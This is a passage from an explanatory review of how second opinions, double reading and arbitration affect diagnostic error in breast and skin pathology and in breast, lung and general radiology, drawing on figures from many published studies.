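The improvement on the atypia slide comes entirely from the rule for three-way splits. At least two of three readers choose atypia in 47% of trios, which is no better than one reader alone. In another 20%, one reader chooses benign, one atypia and one DCIS, and the rule selects the middle diagnosis, atypia, which happens to be the panel's. If a laboratory instead adopted the third reader's diagnosis in these splits, it would be right in only 54% of all trios.

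Three-way splits occurred in 12.0% of assessments of atypia biopsies, compared with 5.1% overall. Some of the simulated benefit for atypia therefore depends on how a laboratory settles such splits.

### What the 12 strategies achieved

The strategies differed in which biopsies got a second opinion and who gave it. A misclassification is any final diagnosis in a different category from the panel's.

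| Strategy | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| No second opinions | 24.7% |
| Second opinion if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Second opinion if the pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Second opinion on every biopsy | 18.1% |
| High-volume pathologists, no second opinions | 21.5% |
| High-volume pathologists, second opinion on every biopsy | 14.3% |

Second opinions on every biopsy reduced the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 9.9% to 6.0%, and the share that were too mild from 14.8% to 12.1%. The proportional reduction was about twice as large for diagnoses that were too severe as for those that were too mild.

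Reviewing only invasive cancers produced no statistically significant improvement, because pathologists already recognised 96% of them. Yet most US laboratories with a second-opinion policy require only this review. Elmore and colleagues point out that the policy may still have clinical value, since a mistaken diagnosis of invasive cancer has serious consequences. However, it can do little to correct the errors pathologists make most often.

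Of the 115 pathologists, 40 were high-volume, meaning they read at least ten breast biopsies a week. Working alone, high-volume pathologists misclassified 21.5% of biopsies and low-volume pathologists misclassified 26.4%. Even the high-volume pathologists made more errors alone than an average group that reviewed every case. The largest reduction in errors came when low-volume pathologists had high-volume colleagues as second and third readers. The lowest error rate, 14.3%, came when the first reader and the reviewers were all high-volume.

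No strategy solved the problem of atypia. Single readers misclassified 52.2% of these biopsies, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy.

### Why three readers still make so many errors

If each of three pathologists had an independent 24.7% chance of error on every biopsy, and any two errors produced a wrong verdict, a majority vote would be wrong 15.3% of the time:

3 × 0.247² × 0.753 + 0.247³ = 0.153

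The simulated rate was 18.1%, even though the pathologists had worked alone and could not have influenced each other. The calculation is wrong because it assumes that all biopsies are equally difficult. A majority vote of three independent readers reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%, but raises a 70% error rate to 78.4%. If three quarters of biopsies have the 10% rate and one quarter have the 70% rate, a single reader errs on 25% of them, close to the average in the study, and a majority errs on 21.7%. That improvement is only about a third of what three readers would achieve if every biopsy had a 25% error rate.

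The actual gap is wider than the difference between 15.3% and 18.1%, because the simulation's rule is more forgiving than a yes-or-no vote. If one reader's diagnosis is too mild and another's too severe, the third reader's correct diagnosis is in the middle and becomes final. The published readings allow a fairer comparison:

| Assumption about difficulty | Misclassified after second opinions |
|---|---|
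| Every biopsy has the same error rates | 8.7% |
| Each of the four categories has its own error rates | 13.7% |
| Each slide has its own error rates (the simulation) | 18.1% |

Differences between categories account for about half of the gap and would alone produce a phi of about 0.18. Differences between slides within a category account for the rest. Different pathologists tend to misread the same slides, so their errors are correlated.

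A second opinion can help even on a slide that most pathologists get wrong, if they err in different directions. On the atypia slide in the earlier table, 14 of 27 readers were wrong, nine with a milder diagnosis and five with a more severe one. Voting fails when most readers make the same mistake. In 17 of the 240 biopsies, the panel initially disagreed and the participants' most common diagnosis differed from the panel's final one.

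A pathologist may diagnose the same slide differently on a second reading. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months before. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia.

### Which biopsies do pathologists want a colleague to see?

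The participants also recorded, for every reading, whether they would have sought a second opinion in their own practice. *Characteristics associated with requests by pathologists* (2017) reports that they would have for 70% of readings, by choice or because of their laboratory's policy. Leaving policy aside, they wanted one most often when they diagnosed atypia (66%) and least often when they diagnosed invasive cancer (20%).

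Laboratory policy would have required a second opinion on 3,096 readings, but the pathologists wanted one on only 720 of those.

Pathologists were more often wrong on the readings for which they wanted a second opinion. In the 2015 study, they agreed with the panel on 63% of those readings and on 82% of the others. But the readings they wanted a colleague to check made up only 35% of the total and contained about 53% of all errors, so nearly half of the errors were in readings they saw no need to have checked. AI agents that choose what to escalate can likewise leave errors in the decisions they don't escalate.

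The pathologists' confidence was an even weaker guide to their errors. They felt confident in 82% of their readings, and those readings contained roughly 70% of the errors. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting* similarly found that 16 British pathologists were generally very confident, though less so on cases they got wrong.

In the simulation, second opinions also reduced misclassification of biopsies that the first pathologist had not considered difficult or borderline and did not want a colleague to see, though by less than for doubtful cases. Reviewing only the readings that pathologists wanted checked or that policy covered reduced misclassification by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for reviewing everything, and required about 30% fewer second opinions.

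### Over-treatment, under-treatment and cost

Many laboratories use a biopsy's first diagnosis to decide whether to review it. If they get a second opinion only when that diagnosis is atypia or worse, every benign diagnosis is final, including the mistaken ones. A more severe diagnosis can still be changed to benign if the next two readers both make that diagnosis.

On the slides in the earlier table, this rule prevents unnecessary treatment but leads to more missed atypia. For the benign slide, the chance of an excessive diagnosis falls from 30% with one reader to 14%, whereas reviewing every case would reduce it only to 20%. For the atypia slide, the chance of a final benign diagnosis rises from 33% with one reader to 41%, whereas reviewing every case would reduce it to 25%.

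In the simulation, a second review of every initial diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer reduced the share of truly benign biopsies that were overdiagnosed from 12.9% to 6.0%.

A decision analysis published in 2018 used the same pathologists' readings to project the effects of nine strategies on US breast biopsies over the following 12 months. The share of biopsies given the diagnosis the expert panel would have given was 92.2% without second opinions and 95.1% with a second opinion on every biopsy. Second opinions on every biopsy also reduced under-treatment to 2.6%, its lowest level under any of the strategies.

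Over-treatment was lowest when only first diagnoses of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer led to a second opinion. It fell to 1.8% of biopsies, from 4.7% without second opinions. This strategy also had the lowest projected cost of care, $5.907 billion compared with $6.049 billion without second opinions. Reviewing every biopsy was more accurate but did not save money.

The cheapest strategy is not necessarily the best one for patients. A 12-month analysis counts most of the savings from avoiding over-treatment, such as unnecessary surgery, but it may leave out much of the cost of under-treatment, because a missed lesion may not become an expensive cancer until much later.

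### Skin lesions: second opinions that increase the number of misses

The risk of reviewing only severe diagnoses is clearer in skin pathology. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method of combining trios to 240 moles and melanomas. Each of 187 pathologists read 48 of them and placed them in one of five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. The sample again included unusually many difficult cases.

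Single readers misclassified 47.9% of the lesions, and a second opinion on every lesion reduced this only to 44.8%. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but those that were too mild stayed at about 42%. For moderately abnormal moles, second opinions raised the share of diagnoses that were too mild from 62.8% to 65.8%, because most readers made the same kind of mistake and voting reinforced it.

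When only first diagnoses of thicker melanoma got a second opinion, the share of thicker melanomas that ended up with a milder diagnosis rose to 33.6%, from 27.9% with no second opinions. Melanomas that the first pathologist missed were never reviewed, and two colleagues could outvote a first pathologist who had correctly identified one. Overall misclassification stayed at 48.0% because fewer cases received too severe a diagnosis, so a laboratory that monitored only the overall rate would not have noticed the additional misses.

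Expertise made more difference than the number of opinions:

| First reader | Second and third readers | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| General pathologist | None | 52.8% |
| General pathologist | General pathologists | 50.1% |
| General pathologist | Skin specialists | 40.7% |
| Skin specialist | None | 40.5% |
| Skin specialist | Skin specialists | 36.7% |

A general pathologist backed by two specialists did no better than one specialist working alone, so sending cases directly to a specialist, when one is available, gives the same accuracy with fewer readings. Where specialists are scarce, reviewing only the readings on which pathologists want a second opinion preserves much of the benefit. Pathologists wanted one on 43.4% of readings, and reviewing only those reduced misclassification to 45.5%, about three quarters of the improvement from reviewing everything.

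### Does the experiment represent ordinary practice?

Pathologists objected strongly to the 2015 breast study. In a discussion moderated by Halasey, editor of the laboratory magazine *CLP*, David Dabbs of Magee-Women's Hospital argued that in practice nobody asks a pathologist for a diagnosis from a single slide. Pathologists can examine more slides, order special stains and consult colleagues. They also know what their hospital will do after a given diagnosis. Dabbs gave the example of a small needle sample that could show either atypia or low-grade DCIS. A cautious pathologist may choose atypia, knowing that a surgeon will then remove the whole area and give the laboratory much more tissue to examine.

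Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist whom Titus (2015) interviewed for the professional magazine *CAP Today*, went further and argued that the choice between those two labels does not matter if both lead to the same operation. This is a good objection to treating every misclassification as harm, but it is weaker where the diagnosis changes the treatment. A woman mistakenly diagnosed with DCIS may undergo unnecessary radiation or hormone treatment, as the 2015 study notes.

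Elmore and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They used one slide per biopsy so that busy pathologists would take part, and the panel chose the slide that best represented its diagnosis. In the 2016 simulation, they added that nobody could secretly insert 60 complete cases into the daily work of more than 100 pathologists. They advised readers to rely on the results for each diagnostic category, because the overall rate depends on the test's unusual mix of cases. Of the 94 participants who completed a follow-up course, 74% said they always or often saw cases like those in the test.

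The simulation partly addresses the objection that the first study left out second opinions, but it cannot show what happens when pathologists discuss a case or order another stain. In *Take two*, an editorial on the simulation, Bhargava and Davidson (2016) note that pathologists often share challenging cases with colleagues and look outside their department if they can't agree. Critics also told Titus that pathologists frequently know when they need help. The participants' answers only partly support this claim, because many errors were in readings they did not want checked.

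Discussion does not always resolve disagreements between pathologists. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten biopsies that 13 British and Irish experts reviewed because local groups of pathologists had failed to agree on them.

Studies of routine practice include the extra slides and conversations that the experiment left out. *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients* (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018) examined patients who brought a breast cancer diagnosis from another institution to a cancer centre in South Carolina, where specialists reviewed each case together. According to *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care*, which summarises the results, the review changed the interpretation of the pathology for 14 of 70 patients (20%). It also led to further imaging or biopsies for 43 patients, which found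 previously undiagnosed disease in 16. So part of the benefit came from new evidence rather than from reinterpreting existing evidence.

Patients who seek a second opinion at a specialist centre may have unusually difficult cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* also cites a more routine check before surgery, in which reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 403 of 4,950 cases, or about 8%. Neither figure is an error rate. Such studies usually treat the later diagnosis as the better one, so they count every change as a correction and cannot detect when a reviewer has replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

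### When experts are the reference standard

The Breast Pathology Study avoids that problem by comparing both the first and the final diagnosis with that of a separate panel. But the panel's members are pathologists too, and before they discussed the cases, their individual diagnoses matched their eventual consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% for atypia. In Halasey's discussion, Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics, which makes diagnostic tests, cited the atypia figure as evidence that the test cases were unusually difficult.

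Walk also objected that without knowing which women later developed cancer, nobody can tell whose diagnoses were right. Elmore and colleagues concede they have no evidence that the panel predicts patients' outcomes better than the participants do. But they reject later outcomes as a standard because removing the tissue, treatment and closer monitoring all change the course of the disease. A woman who stays healthy after surgery may have had a harmless lesion, or the surgery may have removed a dangerous one.

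As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis twice, once using the participants' most common diagnosis as the standard for the 17 disputed biopsies and once excluding those biopsies. The results changed little, so the main finding, that pathologists often disagree about atypia, does not depend on the panel's verdict in those cases. The check is weaker evidence about whether the panel or the participants were right, because it kept the panel's diagnosis as the standard for the other 223 biopsies.

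The direction of the disagreements suggests that some "errors" are differences in pathologists' thresholds for a more severe diagnosis. Participants gave atypia biopsies a milder diagnosis than the panel about twice as often as a more severe one, and for skin lesions the ratio was more than six to one. Piepkorn and colleagues explain that the features pathologists look for, such as the size and symmetry of a mole, vary continuously, with no objective boundary between one diagnosis and the next. If the panel's threshold is lower than that of most pathologists, second opinions from those pathologists will keep reproducing the disagreement. The simulation will count it as a shared error whether or not the panel's threshold is better for patients.

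The same uncertainty applies to software that researchers test against expert panels. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, for example, used a consensus of three pathologists on 240 digitised biopsies. A program that learned those three pathologists' diagnostic thresholds would score better than a pathologist with different thresholds, even if both served patients equally well.

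## What does a second radiologist add, and what do both readers miss?

In breast screening, second readers find roughly a tenth of the cancers that a programme detects. They also flag many women who have no cancer, and whether those women are recalled depends on how the programme handles disagreements between its two readers. The best evidence comes from routine screening rather than from a test set like the one in the Breast Pathology Study, because the readers were deciding about real patients and later tests showed which of the recalled women had cancer.

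### How double reading can find more cancers and recall fewer women

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2018) analysed a year of records on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. First readers wanted to recall 38,295 of them (4.76%). Second readers wanted to recall another 11,562, bringing the total to 49,857 (6.19%). After arbitration, the centres recalled 32,863 (4.08%). They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged.

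Recalls fell because arbiters decided against recalling 16,994 women whom at least one reader had flagged. The second reader alone had flagged at most 10,935 of these women, since the other 627 whom only that reader flagged were recalled and had cancer. The first reader had therefore wanted to recall at least 6,059 of the women the arbiters dismissed. So the second reader found cancers that the first had missed and, by disagreeing, gave arbiters a reason to re-examine many of the first reader's false alarms.

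*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 mammograms from the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's decision, and either could trigger a recall without arbitration. Second readers added 612 recalls, of which 82 led to a cancer diagnosis and 530 were false alarms.

| Programme and rule | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled without cancer per 1,000 |
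|---|---|---|---|
| England, first reader alone | 4.76% | 8.0 | 39.6 |
| England, either reader | 6.19% | 8.8 | 53.2 |
| England, two readers and arbitration | 4.08% | 8.8 | 32.1 |
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 3.0% | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, either reader | 3.6% | 7.0 | 28.7 |

(The abstract of the Dutch paper gives 24.4 false alarms per 1,000 for the first reader, but the counts in its results give 23.4.)

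The second reader increased the number of cancers found by about 10% in England and 13% in the Netherlands, but false alarms fell by 19% in England and rose by 23% in the Netherlands. The programmes also differ in that Dutch women attend every two years rather than every three, and Dutch readers recall fewer women to begin with. The English figures are better evidence for the effect of the rule, because they come from applying different rules to the same readings. But they count only cancers found after arbitration, so if arbiters dismissed some women who had cancer, the first reader alone would have found more than 8.0 per 1,000.

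Arbitration makes little difference if the readers rarely disagree. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) covers 106,093 Dutch screens from an earlier period, when second readers could see the first reader's decision and radiologists recalled very few women. Compared with recalling every woman either radiologist flagged, discussing disagreements avoided 25 recalls but missed one cancer.

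Duijm and colleagues also had two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read every mammogram as a pair. They could therefore compare five ways of combining the readings:

| Readers and rule | Women recalled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss disagreements | 1.36% | 68.6% |
| The same, plus a radiologists' review of women whom only the radiographers flagged | 1.48% | 73.2% |
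| One radiologist or the radiographers can trigger a recall | 1.96% | 75.2% |
| Either radiologist or the radiographers can trigger a recall | 2.04% | 76.9% |

Adding the radiographers to one radiologist would have found 87 more cancers, compared with 37 for a second radiologist, but it would also have added nearly six times as many recalls. The figure of 87 assumes that tests at the time would have confirmed 27 cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

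The benefit also depended on who the second radiologist was. The eight radiologists' sensitivities as single readers ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and those with longer experience did not find more cancers. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

### Do the extra cancers matter?

The cancers that only second readers found in England tended to be less advanced. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* gives more detail from the English study. A cancer's grade describes how abnormal its cells look, and high-grade cancers usually grow faster.

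| | First reader's cancers | Second reader's extra cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| Mean size of invasive cancers | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Low-grade share of invasive cancers | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| High-grade share of invasive cancers | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| High-grade share of DCIS | 63.9% | 56.9% |

In the Dutch series, 59% of the extra invasive cancers were low-grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Differences in size and spread to the lymph nodes were not statistically significant, but there were only 61 extra invasive cancers.

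Second readers may be catching cancers early, when treatment works best, or they may be adding to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Tumour size doesn't show which is happening, because a tumour that one reader overlooks is likely to be small whether or not it is dangerous. Not all of the extra cancers were of a harmless type, since about one in seven of the invasive cancers and more than half of the DCIS were high-grade.

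Interval cancers, which come to light between screens, provide a better test. A cancer that would never cause symptoms is unlikely to be found this way, so if double reading reduces interval cancers, some of the extra cancers it detects must have been ones that would soon have come to light anyway. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combine three studies covering 235,708 mammograms and estimate that double reading reduces interval cancers by 22%, or 48 per 100,000 screens. The uncertainty range for the reduction is wide, from 5% to 36%, and the studies date from the era of film mammograms. The guideline panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Ten of its members called the benefits small and nine called them moderate.

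The same panel notes that double reading helps more when readers have less experience. When both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, as English readers must, the studies it reviewed found more recalls and false alarms with double reading. The later English cohort, which had fewer recalls, is an exception.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a Spanish study of 28,636 women, found 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the 11 extra cancers are 7% of the 148, close to the English figure of 8.9%, so the study may have been too small to confirm an effect of the usual size. The paper concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. Coolen and colleagues reply that radiologists account for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a Dutch screen, so going back to single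 reading would save little.

All these comparisons assume that a first reader behaves like a reader working alone. In the English study, readers knew whether they were first or second. A first reader who expects a colleague to catch any mistake may look less carefully, and the data would then overstate what the second reader adds. But a first reader who knows that an arbiter will dismiss most false alarms may flag doubtful cases more freely. A lone reader might then find fewer cancers than the first reader did, and the data would understate the benefit. Taylor-Phillips et al. and Coolen et al. both warn of this problem, but neither could measure it. A programme could measure it by randomly assigning some women to a single reader who knows that nobody will check the result.

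### Second readers in lung screening and general radiology

Double reading added little in NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian trial of lung cancer screening by CT (computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays). *No benefit for consensus double reading* (Wang, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2012) reports that single reading flagged 71 of the 74 people with lung cancer and double reading flagged 73. Double reading increased the number of people with a positive result only from 1,553 to 1,570.

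Only three cancers were missed, so a second reader had very little to correct. Software measured the size of each nodule (a small spot in the lung), which left the readers less to disagree about. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a news report on the study, adds that second readers found 19% more nodules. But each person's result depended on the most suspicious nodule, which the first reader had usually seen. Re-reading the scans of all 7,557 participants would take one radiologist about 250 working days. The trial would have needed more than 80,000 participants to confirm such a small gain, so "no benefit" in the title means the researchers could not distinguish the gain from chance.

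*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of ordinary hospital radiology, excluding mammography and screening. The rate of significant discrepancies between readers ranged from 0.4% to 22%. Double reading generally raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, which would be expected if most studies counted a finding when either reader flagged it. For breast MRI, sensitivity rose from 80% to 91% and specificity fell from 88% to 81%. In a study of CT scans of the colon, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and false positives from 5 to 10.

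Many disagreements between radiologists had no effect on treatment. In one study of CT scans after accidents, a second radiologist disagreed with 30% of the first readings, but doctors changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. Settling disagreements with a third independent reading was more useful in a study of chest X-rays, where it reduced errors by 37% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

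Specialists changed far more reports than ordinary second readers did. *Second image interpretations change patient management* describes a 2018 review by Andrew Rosenkrantz and colleagues, in which 32.2% of 12,676 second readings differed from the first and 18.6% changed the patient's care. These figures may overstate the benefit. Geijer and Geijer point out that the specialist studies they reviewed have the same weakness as studies of routine pathology review, in that the second reader was also the reference standard. Second readers do make mistakes. In another study of accident victims, a check found that they had missed injuries in 14 of 177 patients.

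Geijer and Geijer suggest that hospitals might do better to send images to specialists in the first place, as the skin pathology results also suggested. They cite an estimate that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours in the departments concerned.

### What reviewers find on the earlier images

In the Dutch series, screening found 704 cancers, and doctors diagnosed 162 interval cancers. Many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, so not all 162 were errors shared by both readers.

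Reviewers in England judged that readers should have caught 7% of interval cancers. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* compares similar reviews from other countries. A Welsh review of 692 cases classed 17.7% as missed, and an Italian review of 130 cases classed 22% as missed and another 24% as showing minimal signs.

Part of the variation comes from the method. In the Italian study, three experts read the earlier mammograms mixed with normal ones, without knowing which women had cancer. A cancer counted as a minimal sign if only one expert would have recalled the woman, and as missed if more than one would have. In *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening* (Hovda, Hoff and colleagues, 2021), reviewers examined the earlier images together with those taken at diagnosis. Reviewers who know where the tumour later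 appeared can find faint signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a review in which two radiologists looked at the screening image before the diagnostic one, to limit the effect of hindsight.

The figures are much higher when studies count every visible sign, however slight. In some studies, up to half of breast cancers show something on an earlier mammogram, according to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*. The paper distinguishes misperception, when a radiologist does not notice the lesion, from misinterpretation, when the radiologist notices it but considers it harmless. A second reader can easily correct a momentary lapse of attention, but a tumour that looks harmless may well mislead both readers.

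### How strongly are two radiologists' errors correlated?

A trial in Oslo lets us estimate the error correlation. It compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image and shows some cancers that ordinary mammograms hide. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) reports that each of 24,301 women had her images read independently by four of the trial's eight radiologists. Two used mammograms, one of them with software that marks suspicious spots, and two used tomosynthesis.

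Screening found cancer in 230 women. One mammogram reader missed 84 of them, the other missed 78, and both missed 55. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed only about 28:

expected shared misses = 84 × 78 / 230 = 28

The observed overlap gives a phi of 0.51. Nine of the 55 cancers were invisible on the mammograms even in hindsight, but excluding them only lowers phi to 0.47. Also excluding missed cancers whose signs later reviewers considered too vague to act on lowers it to about 0.40.

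The two mammogram readers' disagreements would not have revealed how many cancers both missed. Together they found 175 cancers, of which both flagged 123. One reader found 146 cancers, including 81% of those the other found. If their errors were independent, that reader would have found about 81% of all cancers, so the total would be about 180 and both readers would have missed only about five. The tomosynthesis readers found 55 cancers that both had missed.

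Estimating phi for the tomosynthesis readers is harder. They missed 36 and 41 of the 230 cancers, but both missed only three, which is fewer than the six expected by chance. This apparently negative correlation arises from the way the 230 cancers were found. A cancer that both tomosynthesis readers missed could be among them only if a radiologist with a less revealing image caught it. Other shared misses would have appeared later, as interval cancers. Skaane and colleagues identified 51 of these and class all of them as missed by both readers on each type of image. The correlation depends heavily on how many of them to include:

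| Cancers counted | Phi, mammogram readers | Phi, tomosynthesis readers |
|---|---|---|
| 230 found by screening | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Also interval cancers that readers should have caught | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Also all other interval cancers | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The middle row adds six interval cancers for mammograms and 13 for tomosynthesis. The tomosynthesis number is higher because reviewers could see more signs on the three-dimensional images. The bottom row counts even invisible tumours as errors, which is reasonable for judging the whole programme but not the readers.

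Most of the correlation probably comes from difficult images, as with the pathologists, who also worked alone. Among cancers that tomosynthesis also detected, reviewers judged that readers should have caught 88% of those that only one mammogram reader missed, compared with 49% of those that both missed.

On CT scans of the lungs, two readers can miss a nodule for the same reason. Zhao, Vliegenthart and Wang found that two readers together detected 78.1% of nodules and software detected 96.7%. Of the nodules the readers missed, 69.7% were attached to other structures, mostly blood vessels. A third radiologist would probably have missed many of the same nodules, but the software could find them because it did not have the same difficulty with attached nodules.

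Radiologists also share false alarms. We can roughly estimate how often from figures in Norway, where two readers score each mammogram without seeing each other's scores. On average, each reader flagged 49 of every 1,000 women, and at least one reader flagged 77, so both must have flagged about 21. A single reader correctly flagged 5.2 women per 1,000, so at most 5.2 of those 21 had cancer. Both readers therefore flagged at least 16 women per 1,000 who did not have cancer, compared with about two if their false alarms were independent. This gives a phi of at least 0.33 among women without cancer. Norway holds a consensus meeting about every woman either reader flags, so these shared false alarms are reviewed again.

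### Would different pairs of readers do better?

A screening programme might find more cancers without additional readings if it could pair radiologists who miss different ones. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023), the source of the Norwegian figures, looked for a way to do this using 3,592,414 examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. The study classified readers by whether they found many or few cancers and whether they flagged many or few women. It then compared random pairing with six strategies that paired readers who were similar or opposite on one or both measures.

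No pairing strategy differed significantly from random pairing in any country. In England, random pairs found 9.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.9 to 9.4 under the six strategies. Individual English pairs differed much more, from fewer than 7.6 per 1,000 when both readers were poor at finding cancers to more than 10.5 when both were good at it. But a programme has to use all its readers, so pairing two good ones leaves the weaker ones to be paired with each other.

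These results do not rule out a better way of pairing. The margin of error for random pairs in England was about 0.8 cancers per 1,000, roughly as much as the second reader adds in total, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also paired readers by their overall rates, but two radiologists with the same detection rate may miss the same cancers or different ones. Each mammogram had only two readers, so nobody could know what another pair would have decided. Gommers and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which some pairings were more accurate than others, but it was not designed to identify the best pairs in advance.

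Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, asked whether a diagnostician's agreement with others reveals how accurate that person is. Suppose a radiologist is right with probability p₁ and a colleague with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁ × p + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p)

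If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time will agree with the colleague on 74% of cases, and one who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%. The more accurate radiologist will agree with colleagues more often as long as the colleagues are right more often than wrong.

The researchers tested this prediction on 101 American radiologists who each read the same 155 mammograms, 27 of them from women with cancer. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both ranked the radiologists identically. Among 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, it was 0.83. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify the better diagnosticians. The best ones tended to make similar decisions, while weak ones made different kinds of mistakes. Groups of three who often agreed also reached better majority decisions, mainly because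 their members were more accurate.

This method can help a hospital choose a good second reader when it has no record of past accuracy, but the hospital cannot use it to tell whether two readers share errors, because shared errors also raise agreement. Two readers with 80% accuracy and a phi of 0.5 agree on 84% of cases, while two independent readers with 90% accuracy agree on 82%. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that their result can fail when correlations differ between groups of people or cases. They also found that agreement did not predict accuracy on "wicked" cases, those that most of the diagnosticians got wrong. A radiologist who spots a cancer that most colleagues miss will disagree with them and so look less reliable.

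Combining more opinions can help, which shows that radiologists don't share all their errors. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues pooled several radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. They tested a majority rule and a quorum rule, which recalls a woman if a set number of radiologists favor it. Both rules found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. But the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that, in a later study of breast and skin cancer, a group outperformed its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. If their abilities differed too much, the best diagnostician did better alone.

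## How often is the arbiter wrong?

Arbiters who dismiss a suspicious mammogram are usually right, because most suspicious mammograms are false alarms. In a large Norwegian study, only 1.3% of the women whose mammograms were dismissed at consensus meetings were diagnosed with breast cancer within the next two years. But if every one of those diagnoses counts as an error, the meetings also dismissed about a third of the cancers that only one of the two radiologists had flagged, which a single reader could have missed.

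### Who arbitrates, and what they see

In Norway, the two radiologists who first read the mammogram discuss it at a consensus meeting and call in a third if they can't agree. British arbiters can look up both readers' decisions, written opinions and sketches of suspicious areas, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). They therefore know that a reader has flagged something suspicious, and where.

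In Norway, a radiologist flags a woman by scoring either breast 2 or higher on a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (highly suspicious). The meetings also discuss women whom both radiologists flagged. ECIBC, the European Commission's breast cancer initiative, noted a lack of published studies on discussing such cases, and the Norwegian records partly fill that gap.

### Cancers that Norwegian consensus meetings dismissed

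*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 Norwegian screens, and 76,375 of them went to a consensus meeting. The meetings dismissed 40,312, slightly more than half. For 23.6% of the 5,611 cancers that screening found, only one radiologist had flagged the screen, so a single reader's suspicion was often worth following up. Of the dismissed screens, 117 were followed by interval cancers, which made up 6.5% of all interval cancers.

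A later analysis of 487,118 women screened between 2006 and 2017 gives a similar share of cancers that only one radiologist flagged, 23.0%. By coincidence, it also found 117 interval cancers after dismissals, but these made up 12.8% of the total. It also counted cancers found at the next screen two years later, which gives a fuller picture of what the meetings missed:

| Flagged by | Discussed | Dismissed | Cancers found after recall | Later cancers among dismissed women |
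|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 35,818 | 27,008 (75%) | 697 | 340 |
| Both radiologists | 14,204 | 3,234 (23%) | 2,327 | 54 |

The meetings missed at most 2% of the cancers that both radiologists had flagged and at most 33% of those flagged by only one. These are upper limits for the cancers in the table, because some of the later cancers may have started after the screen or appeared somewhere other than where the radiologist had flagged. But about a fifth of the women had no next screen in the data, so the study must have left out some later cancers.

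Among women whom one radiologist had flagged, the meetings recalled 13 for every cancer found. Recalling the 27,008 women they dismissed would have meant at least 79 recalls for each additional cancer. But interval cancers that followed a dismissal were no milder than those that followed two negative readings. Their median size was 20 mm, compared with 19 mm, and they had spread to the lymph nodes about as often.

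Even a perfect arbiter would have prevented few interval cancers. Of the 911 in the later study, 735 (81%) occurred in women to whom both radiologists had given the lowest score, so their cases were never discussed at a meeting. Another 59 occurred after a recall in which further tests found no cancer. However, the radiologists probably made no error in many of the 735 cases. Reviewers who know where a tumour later appeared find visible signs on only 20–25% of earlier mammograms. If that range applies here, both radiologists overlooked something visible in roughly 150 to 180 women, not many more than the 117 who were dismissed at meetings.

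### What arbitration costs in missed cancers

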